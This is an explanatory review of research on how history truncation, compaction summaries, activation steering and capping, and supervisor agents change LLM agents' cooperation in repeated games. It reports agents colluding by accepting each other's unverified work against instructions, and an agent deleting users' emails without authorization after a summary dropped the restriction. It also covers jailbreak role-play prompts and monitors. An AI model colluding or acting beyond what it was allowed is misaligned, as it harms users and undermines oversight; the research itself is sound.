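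Ordinary training also affects how models respond to a longer history. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, compared history windows of 2 and 40 rounds in 21 small models, three from each of seven families. In each family, one model had only been pretrained on text, another had also been trained on example answers, and the third had further training on preferences or rewards. On average across six games, the longer window lowered cooperation by 1 point in the pretrained-only models, 8 points in those also trained on example answers, and 11 points in those with further training on preferences or rewards. It raised cooperation in five of the seven pretrained-only models.

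The memory curse seems to arise mostly in the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. But in most of the games, the pretrained models also changed their choices less when the payoffs changed, so some of their steadiness may come from responding less to the prompt overall. The average declines are also much smaller than the largest ones in the first study.

### An older experiment with the opposite result

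Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, found that a longer history could raise cooperation. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, all now long out of date, in 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma games with the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments. To decide how much history to show in the main experiment, they first tried several window lengths against an opponent that always defected, repeating each game 100 times.

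Against an opponent that never cooperated, Llama 2 began to defect consistently after about 5 to 10 rounds, whether it saw only the last 10 rounds or the full history. It kept defecting to the end with the 10-round window, but with the full history it soon began to cooperate again, and after round 50 it cooperated almost every time. Fontana and colleagues suggest this may be because Llama 2 had a built-in preference for positive words such as "cooperate" and was poor at drawing conclusions from a long prompt.

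They then fixed the window at 10 rounds for all the remaining experiments. They reasoned that defection is the only logical reply once an agent has recognized such an opponent, so the right window is one that produces defection. This is a sensible way to check whether a model is following the game. Llama 2's return to cooperation earned it nothing and looks more like a mistake than generosity.

The researchers chose the window by looking at cooperation, which they then went on to measure. Llama 2 hardly ever cooperated against opponents that cooperated at random up to 40% of the time, and the researchers describe this as part of the model's behavioral profile. With the full history, it might have cooperated much more. The reported rate for hostile opponents is probably too low as an estimate of the model's behavior without truncation, but nobody ran the comparison that would show by how much.

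The length of the history made no difference for the other two models. Against the constant defector, Llama 3 soon settled on defection and GPT-3.5 drifted slowly toward it, whether they saw the last 10 rounds or the full history.

### What decides the direction

The effect depends mostly on what the removed rounds contain. In the trust game, agents with long windows were mostly reading about defections, and hiding the older ones raised cooperation. If a cooperative arrangement depends on the older rounds, hiding them can end it. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) describes a small pilot with the 2026 model GPT-6-Luna in which pairs of agents had fallen into accepting each other's unverified work, against their instructions. The pairs kept doing so when they could see their full history but stopped when they could see only the last two episodes.

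The effect of cutting off history also depends on how the model behaves with little or none. Most of the models in *The Memory Curse* rarely cooperated in the public goods and trust games with a window of zero, since they had no way to reward or punish anyone. Newer models may behave similarly. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that six recent models, including some from the Gemini 3 family, consistently defected in single-round games. Models like these would probably stop cooperating in most cases if all their history were removed.

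Other models cooperate readily by default. Mistral-7B contributed 66% of the time in the public goods game with no history and 50% of the time with 80 rounds of history. *Coopshift* also tested its trained models with and without records from real public goods games. When the prompt said that another round was likely, hiding the records raised contributions by 16 points in the models trained on example answers and by 22 points in those with further training.

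A model also has to be able to use the history. Llama 2 had more evidence against its opponent with the full record than with ten rounds, but acted on it less.

There is no reason to expect one history window to suit every case. According to *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), people in one experiment cooperated most when they could remember the past two rounds, while the best range was 5 to 10 past interactions in some simulations and 20 to 50 in others. The length of the game also matters, because windows of 10, 20, 40 and 80 rounds all cover the full history of a ten-round game.

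No one has yet tested the large proprietary models on sale in late 2026 in long games of this kind. The two studies of the memory curse used open-weight models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters, and the pilot with GPT-6-Luna used a checking task with five saved histories. Newer models may use long records better, which could make them more forgiving or more exact in their retaliation. Researchers cannot yet predict whether truncating these models' history will raise or lower cooperation, and would have to test at least two window lengths to find out.

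## What do forced summaries keep and lose?

Unlike truncation, compaction leaves a summary of what it removes. The summary usually covers the goal and the state of the work well enough for the agent to finish its task. It more often omits instructions about how to work and what to avoid. In a social dilemma, it would also have to cover promises, debts and past defections. Two summaries of the same record can give opposite impressions of a partner. No published experiment appears to have measured how replacing raw history with a summary changes cooperation rates, so any effect has to be inferred from other tasks.

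### How compaction works

Compaction starts when the history reaches a set length, usually 90% to 95% of the context window (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*). The scaffold asks a model to summarize the history, then starts a fresh context containing the summary, and the agent continues from there.

The summarization prompt influences what survives. Salle and colleagues used a prompt to ask for the work done, the files involved, the next steps, and "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist". *Beyond Token Savings*, a 2026 paper on compaction, includes a stricter template with sections for the task (limited to one sentence), files changed, files read, commands and their results, and the current state. The template has no section for rules or promises.

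In most scaffolds the agent's own model writes the summary, but a different model can do it. *SUMONE* (2026) describes a small model trained only to summarize other agents' runs. Its summaries led to better results than the agents' own, at a lower total cost. In a study of cooperation, an agent with a separate summarizer would act partly on another model's description of its partner.

Scaffolds also differ in what they keep word for word. Salle and colleagues kept the system prompt and summarized the rest, while other scaffolds also keep recent turns or open files. An instruction in the system prompt remains after every compaction, but one in the first user message is lost unless the summary restates it. Two studies could use the same game, model and summary prompt and still get different results because they put the rules in different places.

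Each new compaction works from the previous summary and whatever has happened since, so a detail that one summary omits usually stays lost unless someone states it again. Scaffolds often store the full transcript, but summarizing it afresh each time is slow and expensive. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop et al., 2026) estimates that turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, displays a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

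### Tasks survive better than rules

Salle and colleagues tested compaction on long tasks such as replicating machine learning papers (PaperBench) and rebuilding a program from its executable file and documentation (ProgramBench). They used one scaffold and varied the length at which compaction began from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and about twice at the highest.

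Changing the token count at which compaction began made little difference to the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which both have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest setting and about 0.60 when compaction began at 260,000 tokens or later. Each task had only two runs per setting, and the scores exclude runs that produced no valid submission, so small effects could have gone unnoticed.

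The ProgramBench prompt also contained three rules against cheating, which appeared only in the first user message. The rules prohibited the agent from copying the original program, using the internet, or submitting work derived from the original. A judge model checked whether each summary restated them, and its verdicts agreed closely with a human's on a sample of 110 summaries.

| Model | Average number of rules missing, out of 3 | Summaries missing all three |
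|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |

The first summary omitted 0.92 rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, despite an instruction in the summary prompt to include lasting constraints. Some of this rise may come from the mix of models. The two GPT models compacted more often than Opus, so they count for more in the later averages, and their first summaries already omitted more rules.

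Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions in which users gave the agent 269 instructions. The next summary omitted 6.2% of the instructions that specified what to build. It omitted instructions about how to work (35.9%) and limits on what the agent could change (36.8%) at about six times that rate. A second judge model detected more omissions overall, but the pattern was the same.

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the rules, though not correctly. A coding agent can also recover much of what the summary leaves out by rereading its files, which helps explain the steady scores. An agent in a repeated game may have no such files, so if the summary omits a promise the agent made to a partner in conversation, it may have no other record of it.

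### Does losing a rule change behavior?

An agent can follow a rule that its summary omits, perhaps because it would have behaved that way anyway. In ProgramBench runs with no violation before the first compaction, agents broke a rule in 0.6% of cases when the latest summary had omitted it and 0.3% when the summary had kept it. In the real coding sessions, the figures were 29% and 19% for instructions that became relevant again. Both differences could easily be due to chance, as Salle and colleagues acknowledge. Opus broke a rule in 12 runs, and in 10 of them it first did so before any compaction.

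*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from an email experiment. The researchers asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but to take no action until told. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterward. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the restriction.

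The "continue" message came only after compaction, so it may have caused some of the deletions. A cleaner comparison used the same summaries and mailboxes but repeated the restriction in that message. This cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because the summary could also change the task. In one session, it turned a request for suggestions into the task of deleting promotional emails and spam.

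In larger tests, Wang and colleagues inserted restrictions into long conversations, and the summaries kept only 17% of them on average, compared with 81% in the real sessions that Salle and colleagues studied. The gap is probably partly because Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller models and often stitched unrelated conversations together. They raised retention above 90% by having a separate program collect the user's restrictions and append them to each summary. An agent with this fix has two stabilizers, compaction and re-injection, and a single cooperation rate would combine their effects.

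### Isolating the effect of a summary

Whole runs with and without compaction are hard to compare because one different action early on can change everything that follows, so the runs may diverge for reasons unrelated to the summary. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, avoided this problem by stopping at a single decision and changing only the history the agent could see.

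Their agent, running MiniMax-M3, used simulated apps through a set of commands and could look up earlier facts again. For each compaction, the researchers built four versions of the history:

- the full history
- the previous summary followed by the recent events in full
- the new summary, which covers both
- the previous summary with the recent events left out

All four then continued with the same later steps up to the same decision. The researchers sampled 24 next actions from each version without carrying any of them out. They measured how far each set of choices differed from those made with the full history, using the total variation distance:

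distance = ½ × the sum over all actions of |p(a) − q(a)|

Here p(a) and q(a) are the shares of samples in which the agent chose action a under the two versions. If, with the full history, the agent pays a bill in 18 of 24 samples and checks its balance in the other 6, but with the summary it does each in 12, the distance is 0.25. The distance ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when no action is chosen under both versions.

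After a correction for sampling noise, the average distance was 0.149 when the agent saw recent events in full, 0.233 when it saw them only through the new summary, and 0.289 when it did not see them at all. By this measure, the summary preserved about 40% of the influence that the recent events had when shown in full. Because the task, the decision and the later steps were the same, the difference must come from how the agent saw the recent events. The summary may have omitted something, distorted it, or included it in a form that the agent didn't use.

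In a separate test, Min and colleagues compared summaries with truncation by sampling the agent's next action 10 times where a run had ended. With the full history, the agent recognized that it should stop in 67% of samples. With the history shortened to about 2,000 tokens, it did so in 45% of samples after a summary and 77% after truncation. A truncated history still shows the latest actions and their results in order, which may make it easier for the agent to tell that it has finished.

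Whether summaries or truncation worked better depended on the model. On the main set of test tasks, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, MiniMax-M3 succeeded 71% of the time with a standard summary prompt and 64% with truncation. Kimi-K2.7-Code succeeded 46% of the time with the summary prompt and 58% with truncation. Min and colleagues then used a model to rewrite the summary prompt, based on which summaries had led to fewer failed or repeated actions. With the new prompt, Kimi succeeded 84.5% of the time, slightly more than with its full history. A study that reports only that it used compaction therefore leaves out details that can change the results a great deal.

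### What a summary can guarantee

Tirmazi and colleagues treat compaction as a one-way communication problem. One person knows the history and sends a message of limited length to another, who must then answer a question about the history. The sender doesn't know the question in advance and can't add anything later. Similarly, the scaffold compacts an agent's history before anyone knows which parts will matter.

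The shortest summary that can answer a set of questions within a given error rate is provably exactly as long as the shortest message that could do so. Known results about messages therefore also apply to summaries. If a task needs at least a certain amount of information from the history, no model, however capable, can provide it in a shorter summary. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a real model will write the best possible summary. It also covers only one compaction, although further compactions can only lose more information.

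The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses and had Anthropic's compaction service summarize it, telling it that the only later questions would be whether a given address was on the list. Across three trials, the model's answers were wrong 51%, 54% and 56% of the time, no better than guessing. With the full list still in its context, it was wrong 2% of the time. A Bloom filter the same size as the summaries, a standard data structure for this kind of question, would have been wrong about a third of the time.

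The model described the kinds of sites on the list, such as fake bank pages and sports sites, instead of trying to encode the addresses. This example covers only one service and one unusually hard task, but a summary would make the same kind of substitution if it described a partner's general character instead of its record of moves.

### One history, two summaries

Suppose agents A and B have played 80 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and can send each other messages. B defected in rounds 20, 21 and 64 and cooperated in the other 77. After round 64, B apologized and offered A one free defection, which A has not yet used. In return, A promised to cooperate in all other rounds until round 100.

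The scaffold now compacts A's history. One summary says that B is "mostly reliable", and another says that B "has betrayed us". Both are defensible descriptions of the same 80 rounds. This table shows what A would do next under four simple strategies, assuming the scaffold keeps no recent rounds word for word:

| A's strategy | Full history | "Mostly reliable" | "Has betrayed us" |
|---|---|---|---|
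| Copy B's last move | Cooperate | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Defect if B defected in the last 10 rounds | Cooperate | Probably cooperate | Probably defect |
| Defect forever after any defection | Defect | Probably cooperate | Defect |
| Use the free defection now | Defect once | Does not know of it | Does not know of it |

The promise is missing from both summaries too. If A defects twice before round 100, it breaks a promise that its summary doesn't mention, and a researcher reading the full log might call A dishonest. B may take the first defection as the free one it offered and retaliate only after the second.

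The missing details would have taken very little space. There are 82,160 ways to place three defections in 80 rounds, so 17 bits, or about three characters of text, are enough to record which rounds had defections. A summary could easily hold this history, unlike the 15,000 web addresses, but whether it does depends on the prompt and on which details the summarizing model prioritizes.

For example, suppose A would cooperate in 85% of later rounds with its full history, 95% after the favorable summary and 40% after the hostile one. The stabilizer effect is +10 points in some runs and −45 in others. If each summary is equally likely, the average effect is −17.5 points, which is far from the effect in either kind of run. A study with only three runs would also have a one-in-four chance of getting the same summary in all three, which would make the effect look consistent even though it depends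 on the summary.

The effect may also last longer than it would with truncation. B's last defection would drop out of an 80-round history window by round 145, but the undated phrase "has betrayed us" could pass from one summary to the next for hundreds of rounds. New cooperation by B might eventually outweigh it, but Min and colleagues' results suggest that recent events can lose influence once they are summarized.

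### Evidence from social experiments

Liu and colleagues raised cooperation by replacing real rounds with invented cooperative ones, so the content of a summary probably matters too. However, their agents always saw a list of individual rounds, never an overall judgment of the partner.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether cooperation in a 10-round Prisoner's Dilemma changed when the history was presented as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. The largest difference in cooperation between any two formats was 6.2 points for GPT-5.2 and 13.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Gemini difference was not statistically significant, nor were the smaller differences for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. This suggests that format alone matters little in short games. However, the agents could always see the individual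 rounds, so they never had to rely on a summary of them.

*LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) offers the closest comparison of full and summarized social history. Pairs of agents played characters through up to 40 conversations, each with private goals such as persuading the other to donate to charity. The agents saw either full transcripts of all their earlier conversations or a summary of 200 to 300 words for each. A judge model scored how believable the characters were and how well they achieved their goals.

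With full transcripts, both scores fell over time for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, partly because the agents confused current goals with old ones. With summaries, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 kept near-perfect scores, and Llama 3.1 declined less. Goel and Zhu then added five scenarios that required the agents to use what had happened earlier. The agents' goal scores dropped sharply, while people continued to do well in the same scenarios. The agents had only summaries in these scenarios, so the experiment doesn't show whether full transcripts would have helped.

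These scores also don't measure the rate of cooperation, since a character can achieve its goal at its partner's expense. The summary prompt may have encouraged this, because it asked for useful negotiation techniques and the other character's likes, dislikes and habits, but not for what either character had promised.

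## What does steering a model's activations toward a fixed persona do to cooperation?

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes from the text it reads, whereas reminders, truncation and summaries change the text itself. In economic games, researchers have used steering to make small models much more generous or much more selfish. Activation capping is meant instead to keep a model close to its usual helpful character. Nobody seems to have run a capped agent through a long repeated game and counted its cooperative moves. The closest test so far covered only single decisions, and in it capping made two models somewhat less trusting.

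### Finding a direction and adding it

A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces activations for every token. The activations for one token at one layer can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where many traits seem to correspond roughly to directions. To find the direction for a trait, researchers have the model write some responses that show the trait and some that don't, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. Whatever the two groups share, such as topic and language, mostly cancels out.

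Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found a direction for altruism in Qwen2.5-7B this way. The model answered 50 moral dilemmas, with five different prompts encouraging altruism and five discouraging it. GPT-4.1-mini rated every answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other one scored less. The altruism vector x is the average difference in activations across those pairs. To steer the model, they added a multiple of x at layer 20 of 28 while it wrote:

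new activations = old activations + β × x

This kind of steering pushes the model toward altruism when β is positive and away from it when β is negative. The push is the same whatever the model is doing, so it changes an agent that has not drifted as much as one that has.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the direction of a whole character, the helpful "Assistant" that developers train chat models to play. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answered the same 240 questions under five system prompts per role. It also answered the questions as itself. The axis is the difference between the averages:

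Assistant Axis = average activations as the default Assistant − average activations when fully playing a role

The projection of an activation onto this axis shows how Assistant-like the model is at that moment. In Qwen, traits such as transparent, grounded and flexible point toward the Assistant end, while enigmatic, subversive and dramatic point the other way. The axis doesn't measure goodness, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant.

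Lu and colleagues tested when models drift along the axis by having other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Users tended to cause drift when they pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, asked for a particular literary voice or disclosed emotional distress, while bounded tasks and technical questions kept the model in character.

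The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous response. So the model's position seems to depend more on the latest message than on its previous position. A repeated game that sends almost the same prompt every round may therefore cause little drift of this kind, though it may cause more if the agents also talk, plead and accuse each other of cheating.

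Fifteen turns is short for an agent, however. *ContextEcho* (2026), which covers 23 models from 10 organizations, reports persona drift in long agentic coding sessions, even though this kind of work kept Lu and colleagues' models in character. In a closer analysis of up to 1,500 steps, some models drifted almost immediately, others took tens of steps, and one barely drifted. Compacting the history did not reliably reset the drift.

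### The capping rule

Activation capping changes the activations only when the model has moved too far from the Assistant:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v, and τ is the threshold. Although the rule is called a cap, it sets a lower limit on the projection. If the projection is below τ, the rule adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. Otherwise, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

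Lu and colleagues found that capping a single layer did too little, so they capped several adjacent layers at once. The best settings used layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They tried thresholds at four percentiles of the projections in 912,000 earlier responses and chose the 25th, apparently counting from the Assistant end. That threshold is close to the average for ordinary Assistant responses, so much normal text probably falls below it too.

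The researchers tested the cap on 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts that tell the model to play a character who would go along with a harmful request. Without the cap, these prompts worked between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%, so roughly three in ten prompts would still work. It caused no measured loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the cap's settings based on results from these same jailbreaks and tests, which probably makes the cap look slightly better than it is.

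None of the tests involved another player. Lu and colleagues replayed several troubling conversations with the cap on, using the same user messages as before, and the capped models stopped encouraging delusions and social isolation. In a game, however, the partner would respond to the capped agent's different moves, and this could change cooperation as much as the cap itself.

### How a cap can move another trait

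If an activation's projection on the Assistant Axis is 2 and the threshold is 5, the minimum in the rule is 2 − 5 = −3, so the cap adds 3v. If the projection is 7, the cap adds nothing.

Let u be the direction for another trait, such as generosity, also scaled to length 1. If the cosine between u and v is 0.3, adding 3v moves the activations along u by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so the cap shifts them toward generosity even though generosity is not part of its rule. If the cosine were −0.3, the cap would shift them by 0.9 in the opposite direction.

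Results from Lu and colleagues give some reason to expect this kind of overlap. Of the 240 traits they mapped, "generous" was among the five closest to the default Assistant in both Qwen and Llama. Llama's top five also included "diplomatic" and "supportive." In Gemma, the closest traits were less warm, such as "calm" and "methodical."

But these comparisons use the Assistant's average activations, not the axis. The average includes a lot that the Assistant shares with every other role, which the axis subtracts out, so a trait can be close to one and unrelated to the other. Steering along the axis gives slightly better evidence. When Lu and colleagues steered pretrained-only versions of Gemma and Llama toward the Assistant, the models more often described themselves as having agreeable traits such as friendliness and kindness.

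Even an exact cosine between two steering directions would be a poor guide to how steering one behavior affects the other. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured such side effects across 67 behaviors in three open-weight models in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, and the cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in these effects.

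A cosine can't reliably predict the side effects of steering, because it is symmetric and they often aren't. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The 0.9 in the example is therefore only a change in the activations, and the model's generosity could rise, fall or stay the same.

### Steering choices in games

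Sun and Zhang tested their altruism vector in six games, including the Dictator Game, in which one player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. Qwen2.5-7B gave $15 on average without steering and as much as $55 with β = 3. Steering toward altruism also made the model cooperate more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Steering away from altruism was less reliable. It made the model slightly more selfish down to β = −2, but below that the model offered more again in some games. At the most extreme settings, its reasoning no longer matched its choices, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

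Steering could also change what the model wrote more than what it did. In one game, the model had cost the other player $100 and had to decide how much to pay back. Raising β from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism ratings of its responses, but the payment rose by only half.

A separate vector for forgiveness produced a sharper split between what the model wrote and what it did. In a trust game with a partner who had previously betrayed the model, stronger steering raised forgiveness ratings but made the model's choices less forgiving. The steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence, then sent a cautious $30 or so. A study that had a judge score cooperation from the agents' messages would have found that steering increased cooperation, even though the model sent less money.

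Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, studied Llama-3.1-8B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that are easier to interpret. They compared prompts that differed only in whether they called the player generous or selfish, and picked out the features that differed most. They then built a steering vector from a subset of these features, using only the Dictator Game.

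The vector also worked in other games. As the first player in the Trust Game, the model invested an average of 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when steered toward generosity and 2.8% when steered the other way. Contributions in a public goods game also rose with steering toward generosity and fell with steering away from it. Steering hardly changed the model's numerical answers to three reasoning puzzles, so the vector does more than raise or lower the numbers the model gives, but three puzzles are a small test of what else it might affect.

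*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) studies the Prisoner's Dilemma directly. "Nash play" here means mutual defection, the outcome in which neither player can gain by changing its move alone. In Llama-3-8B, the researchers found a direction that controls whether the model cooperates or defects. They "clamped" it, replacing the activation's component along the direction with a fixed value. Clamping overwrites every value, unlike a cap, which raises only values that are too low.

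Without intervention, the model gave cooperation a probability of 39%. As the researchers raised the clamped value from −30 to +30, this probability rose at every step, from 0% to 92.5%. The model's text stayed fluent throughout. Ordinary steering along the same direction also raised cooperation, but the text was already getting worse by the time the probability reached 82%.

These figures are probabilities for the next word at one decision and can differ from how a model plays. The same readout gave cooperation a probability of 82% in Llama-3-70B, but two copies of that model defected in nearly every round when they could reason step by step first. The paper counts this result as full cooperation, which contradicts its own table, so its claim that the readout tracks behavior across models does not hold.

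The direction also probably does not represent cooperation in general. When the researchers renamed the moves Circle and Square but kept the payoffs the same, average cooperation in four models fell from 89–100% to 36–72%. They conclude that the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" trigger the effect. In the Stag Hunt, where both players do best if both choose Stag but Hare is safer, steering toward "cooperation" made the model choose Hare more often.

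Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also repeated the extraction on three new sets of prompts. The resulting directions were nearly identical to one another but almost at right angles to the original, and clamping along them had little effect. Two teams could therefore use the same extraction method, describe it in the same words, and get interventions with very different effects on cooperation.

### Does capping for stability change cooperation?

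In the game experiments above, researchers chose steering directions they expected to affect social choices. When someone caps an agent's activations to keep it stable, any effect on cooperation would be a side effect.

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) ran the closest test in *Social Priors*. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on synthetic documents about people who use AI. In one set, users mostly wanted to help others, and in another they mostly wanted to exploit them. Training on either set moved the model away from the Assistant persona, and the documents about exploitation moved it further. The researchers then applied Lu and colleagues' published activation cap for Qwen to test whether this drift explained the models' different levels of trust.

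In their trust game, the model chooses how much of $10 to send, and the amount triples on its way to the other player. The table shows the average amount sent across 72 versions of the game, calculated from the probabilities the model gave to each whole-dollar amount:

| Training documents | No cap | With cap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users help others | $5.78 | $5.55 | −$0.23 |
| Users exploit others | $4.01 | $3.29 | −$0.72 |

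Kumar and colleagues call these changes minimal, which is reasonable for their question because the gap between the models widened from $1.77 to $2.26. Someone measuring cooperation would find the 18% drop in the second model harder to dismiss. The cap lowered trust in both models, although one might expect it to raise trust because traits like generosity are close to the Assistant. The drop was about three times as large in one model as in the other, so a researcher could not correct for the cap by adding the same amount to every model's score.

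Across the models tested, the cap changed the activations at 32% to 43% of the positions it covered in generated text, and at 56% to 75% of those it covered at the end of the prompt. An agent with this cap would probably play differently from an uncapped one even in the first round, before it could drift.

Much as in the worked example, Kumar and colleagues also found that the direction separating their more trusting model from the less trusting one had cosine similarities of 0.31 to 0.37 with roles and traits such as caregiver, altruist and forgiving. But steering along a combined persona direction changed the amount sent by at most $0.09. A direction can therefore describe how a cooperative model differs from an uncooperative one even if steering along it has little effect on cooperation.

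These results all come from single decisions by models that had been through unusual training. They don't show what happens when an agent drifts during a run, the cap corrects it, and its partners respond. The same researchers also ran longer games in GovSim, the fishing simulation, but without the cap. When one agent trained on the documents about exploitation joined four ordinary ones, none of the 15 groups sustained the fish stock for 12 months. Repeating those runs with a cap on that one agent would show whether pulling it back toward the Assistant protects the fish stock.

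Testing activation capping in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would not require a new design. In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025), researchers steered the personality of one player in a repeated game and told both players about earlier rounds. The same setup would work with a cap in place of the personality vector. Outside researchers would have to use open-weight models, because capping requires access to the activations, which they don't have for models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

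An activation cap's effect on cooperation would probably depend on which character the agent was drifting toward. The cap could raise cooperation if the agent was becoming suspicious or vengeful, but lower it if the agent was becoming self-sacrificing. Both characters may be equally far from the Assistant persona, so the cap could restrain either one.

Assigning the agent a character complicates this further. In one of Lu and colleagues' replays, the user told Qwen to be a broker who helps with insider trading. The capped model still took the role, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. A capped agent told to play a ruthless competitor might soften in the same way, which would raise its cooperation rate. By the usual definition, it would also have drifted, because it would no longer be playing the character in its prompt.

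## When a supervisor agent steps in, whose cooperation is measured?

Reminders, truncation, summaries and activation steering all leave the final choice to the agent. A supervisor agent can replace that choice, or change what the agent knows when it chooses. The recorded cooperation rate then measures the agent and the supervisor together. Most research on supervisors measures task success, so the size of their effect on cooperation is largely unknown.

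### From approval to rewriting

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, built a supervisor called SupervisorAgent for teams of agents that browse the web, run code and answer questions. A simple filter, which uses no language model, checks the team's messages, tool results and memory lookups. It calls the supervisor when it detects an error, a repeated action or a very long result. The supervisor can then do one of four things:

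- approve a repetitive but useful process and let it continue
- add a short hint to what the agent is about to read
- replace a tool result or message with a cleaned or corrected version
- call another agent to check facts or debug

On GAIA, a test of general problem solving, the supervisor cut token use by about 30% and left overall accuracy at 50.9%. But accuracy rose from 19% to 27% on the hardest questions and fell from 53% to 51% on the middle level. Similarly, an overall cooperation rate could stay the same while a supervisor made one agent more generous and another less generous.

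Lin and colleagues call their supervisor non-intrusive because it doesn't alter the agents' design. But it does change what the agents read, and the researchers found that cleaning up that material too much could hurt performance. Apparent noise, such as the structure of a web page or a sign that a text had been cut off, was useful to the agents. In a social dilemma, a supervisor that shortened a partner's message might remove an apology or a threat.

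*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* trains a supervisor that first makes a quick judgment about whether stepping in is worthwhile, and writes an intervention only if it is. In a team of five agents, the supervisor can add a note to a message or reject the message and require another attempt. The training process restarts earlier runs from intermediate points, tries several interventions at each, lets the runs finish, and reinforces the interventions that led to better final answers.

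In the five-agent team, the trained supervisor raised the average score by 5.3 points out of 100 when it intervened at every handoff. An untrained version lowered it by 7.1 points and more than doubled the number of turns. With single agents, the researchers also tested the trained supervisor, a version of Qwen3-8B, on models it had not trained with:

| Supervised model | Score alone | Score with trained supervisor |
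|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (used in training) | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.1 | 48.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.6 | 39.6 |
| Phi-4 | 35.4 | 41.3 |

Llama scored almost 10 points below Qwen on its own but less than 1 point below with the supervisor, and it overtook Phi-4. The supervised scores are therefore a weaker measure of how the models differ. These are search tasks, but a supervisor could also narrow the differences in cooperation rates. A supervisor trained to maximize the players' total payoff would learn to write whatever notes made the agents cooperate.

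### Restarting a conversation

A supervisor can also discard part of a run and let the agents try again. Barbi, Yoran and Geva did this in GovSim, the fishing simulation by Piatti and colleagues, for their 2025 paper *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*. They use "rogue" to mean an agent whose confusion may cause the group to fail, not one with bad intentions.

Their monitor is a small statistical classifier. Its inputs are the agent's uncertainty when writing an amount of fish, measured from the probabilities of the possible next tokens, and how far the game has progressed. The researchers trained it on earlier games to predict whether the group would succeed. If the predicted chance of success falls below a threshold, the system returns to the last discussion and has the agents hold it again. The agents don't know about the reset, which can happen once per game.

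With resets, the share of Qwen-1.5-110B groups that kept the fish stock going for all 12 months rose from 35% (7 of 20) to 55% (11 of 20). The 95% confidence intervals extend about 20 points on each side, so the difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o's groups survived every time with or without resets, but they used 76% of the sustainable catch with resets and 69% without.

Restarts can raise the survival rate without making any agent more cooperative. Suppose a group has a 35% chance of surviving, and a perfect monitor restarts every game that would otherwise fail, once and from the beginning:

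survival rate = 0.35 + (0.65 × 0.35) = 0.58

The agents behave the same in the second attempt as in the first, so the gain comes from discarding failures. Barbi and colleagues repeat only the latest discussion in GovSim, so this is not a prediction of their result, but their monitor selects runs in a similar way.

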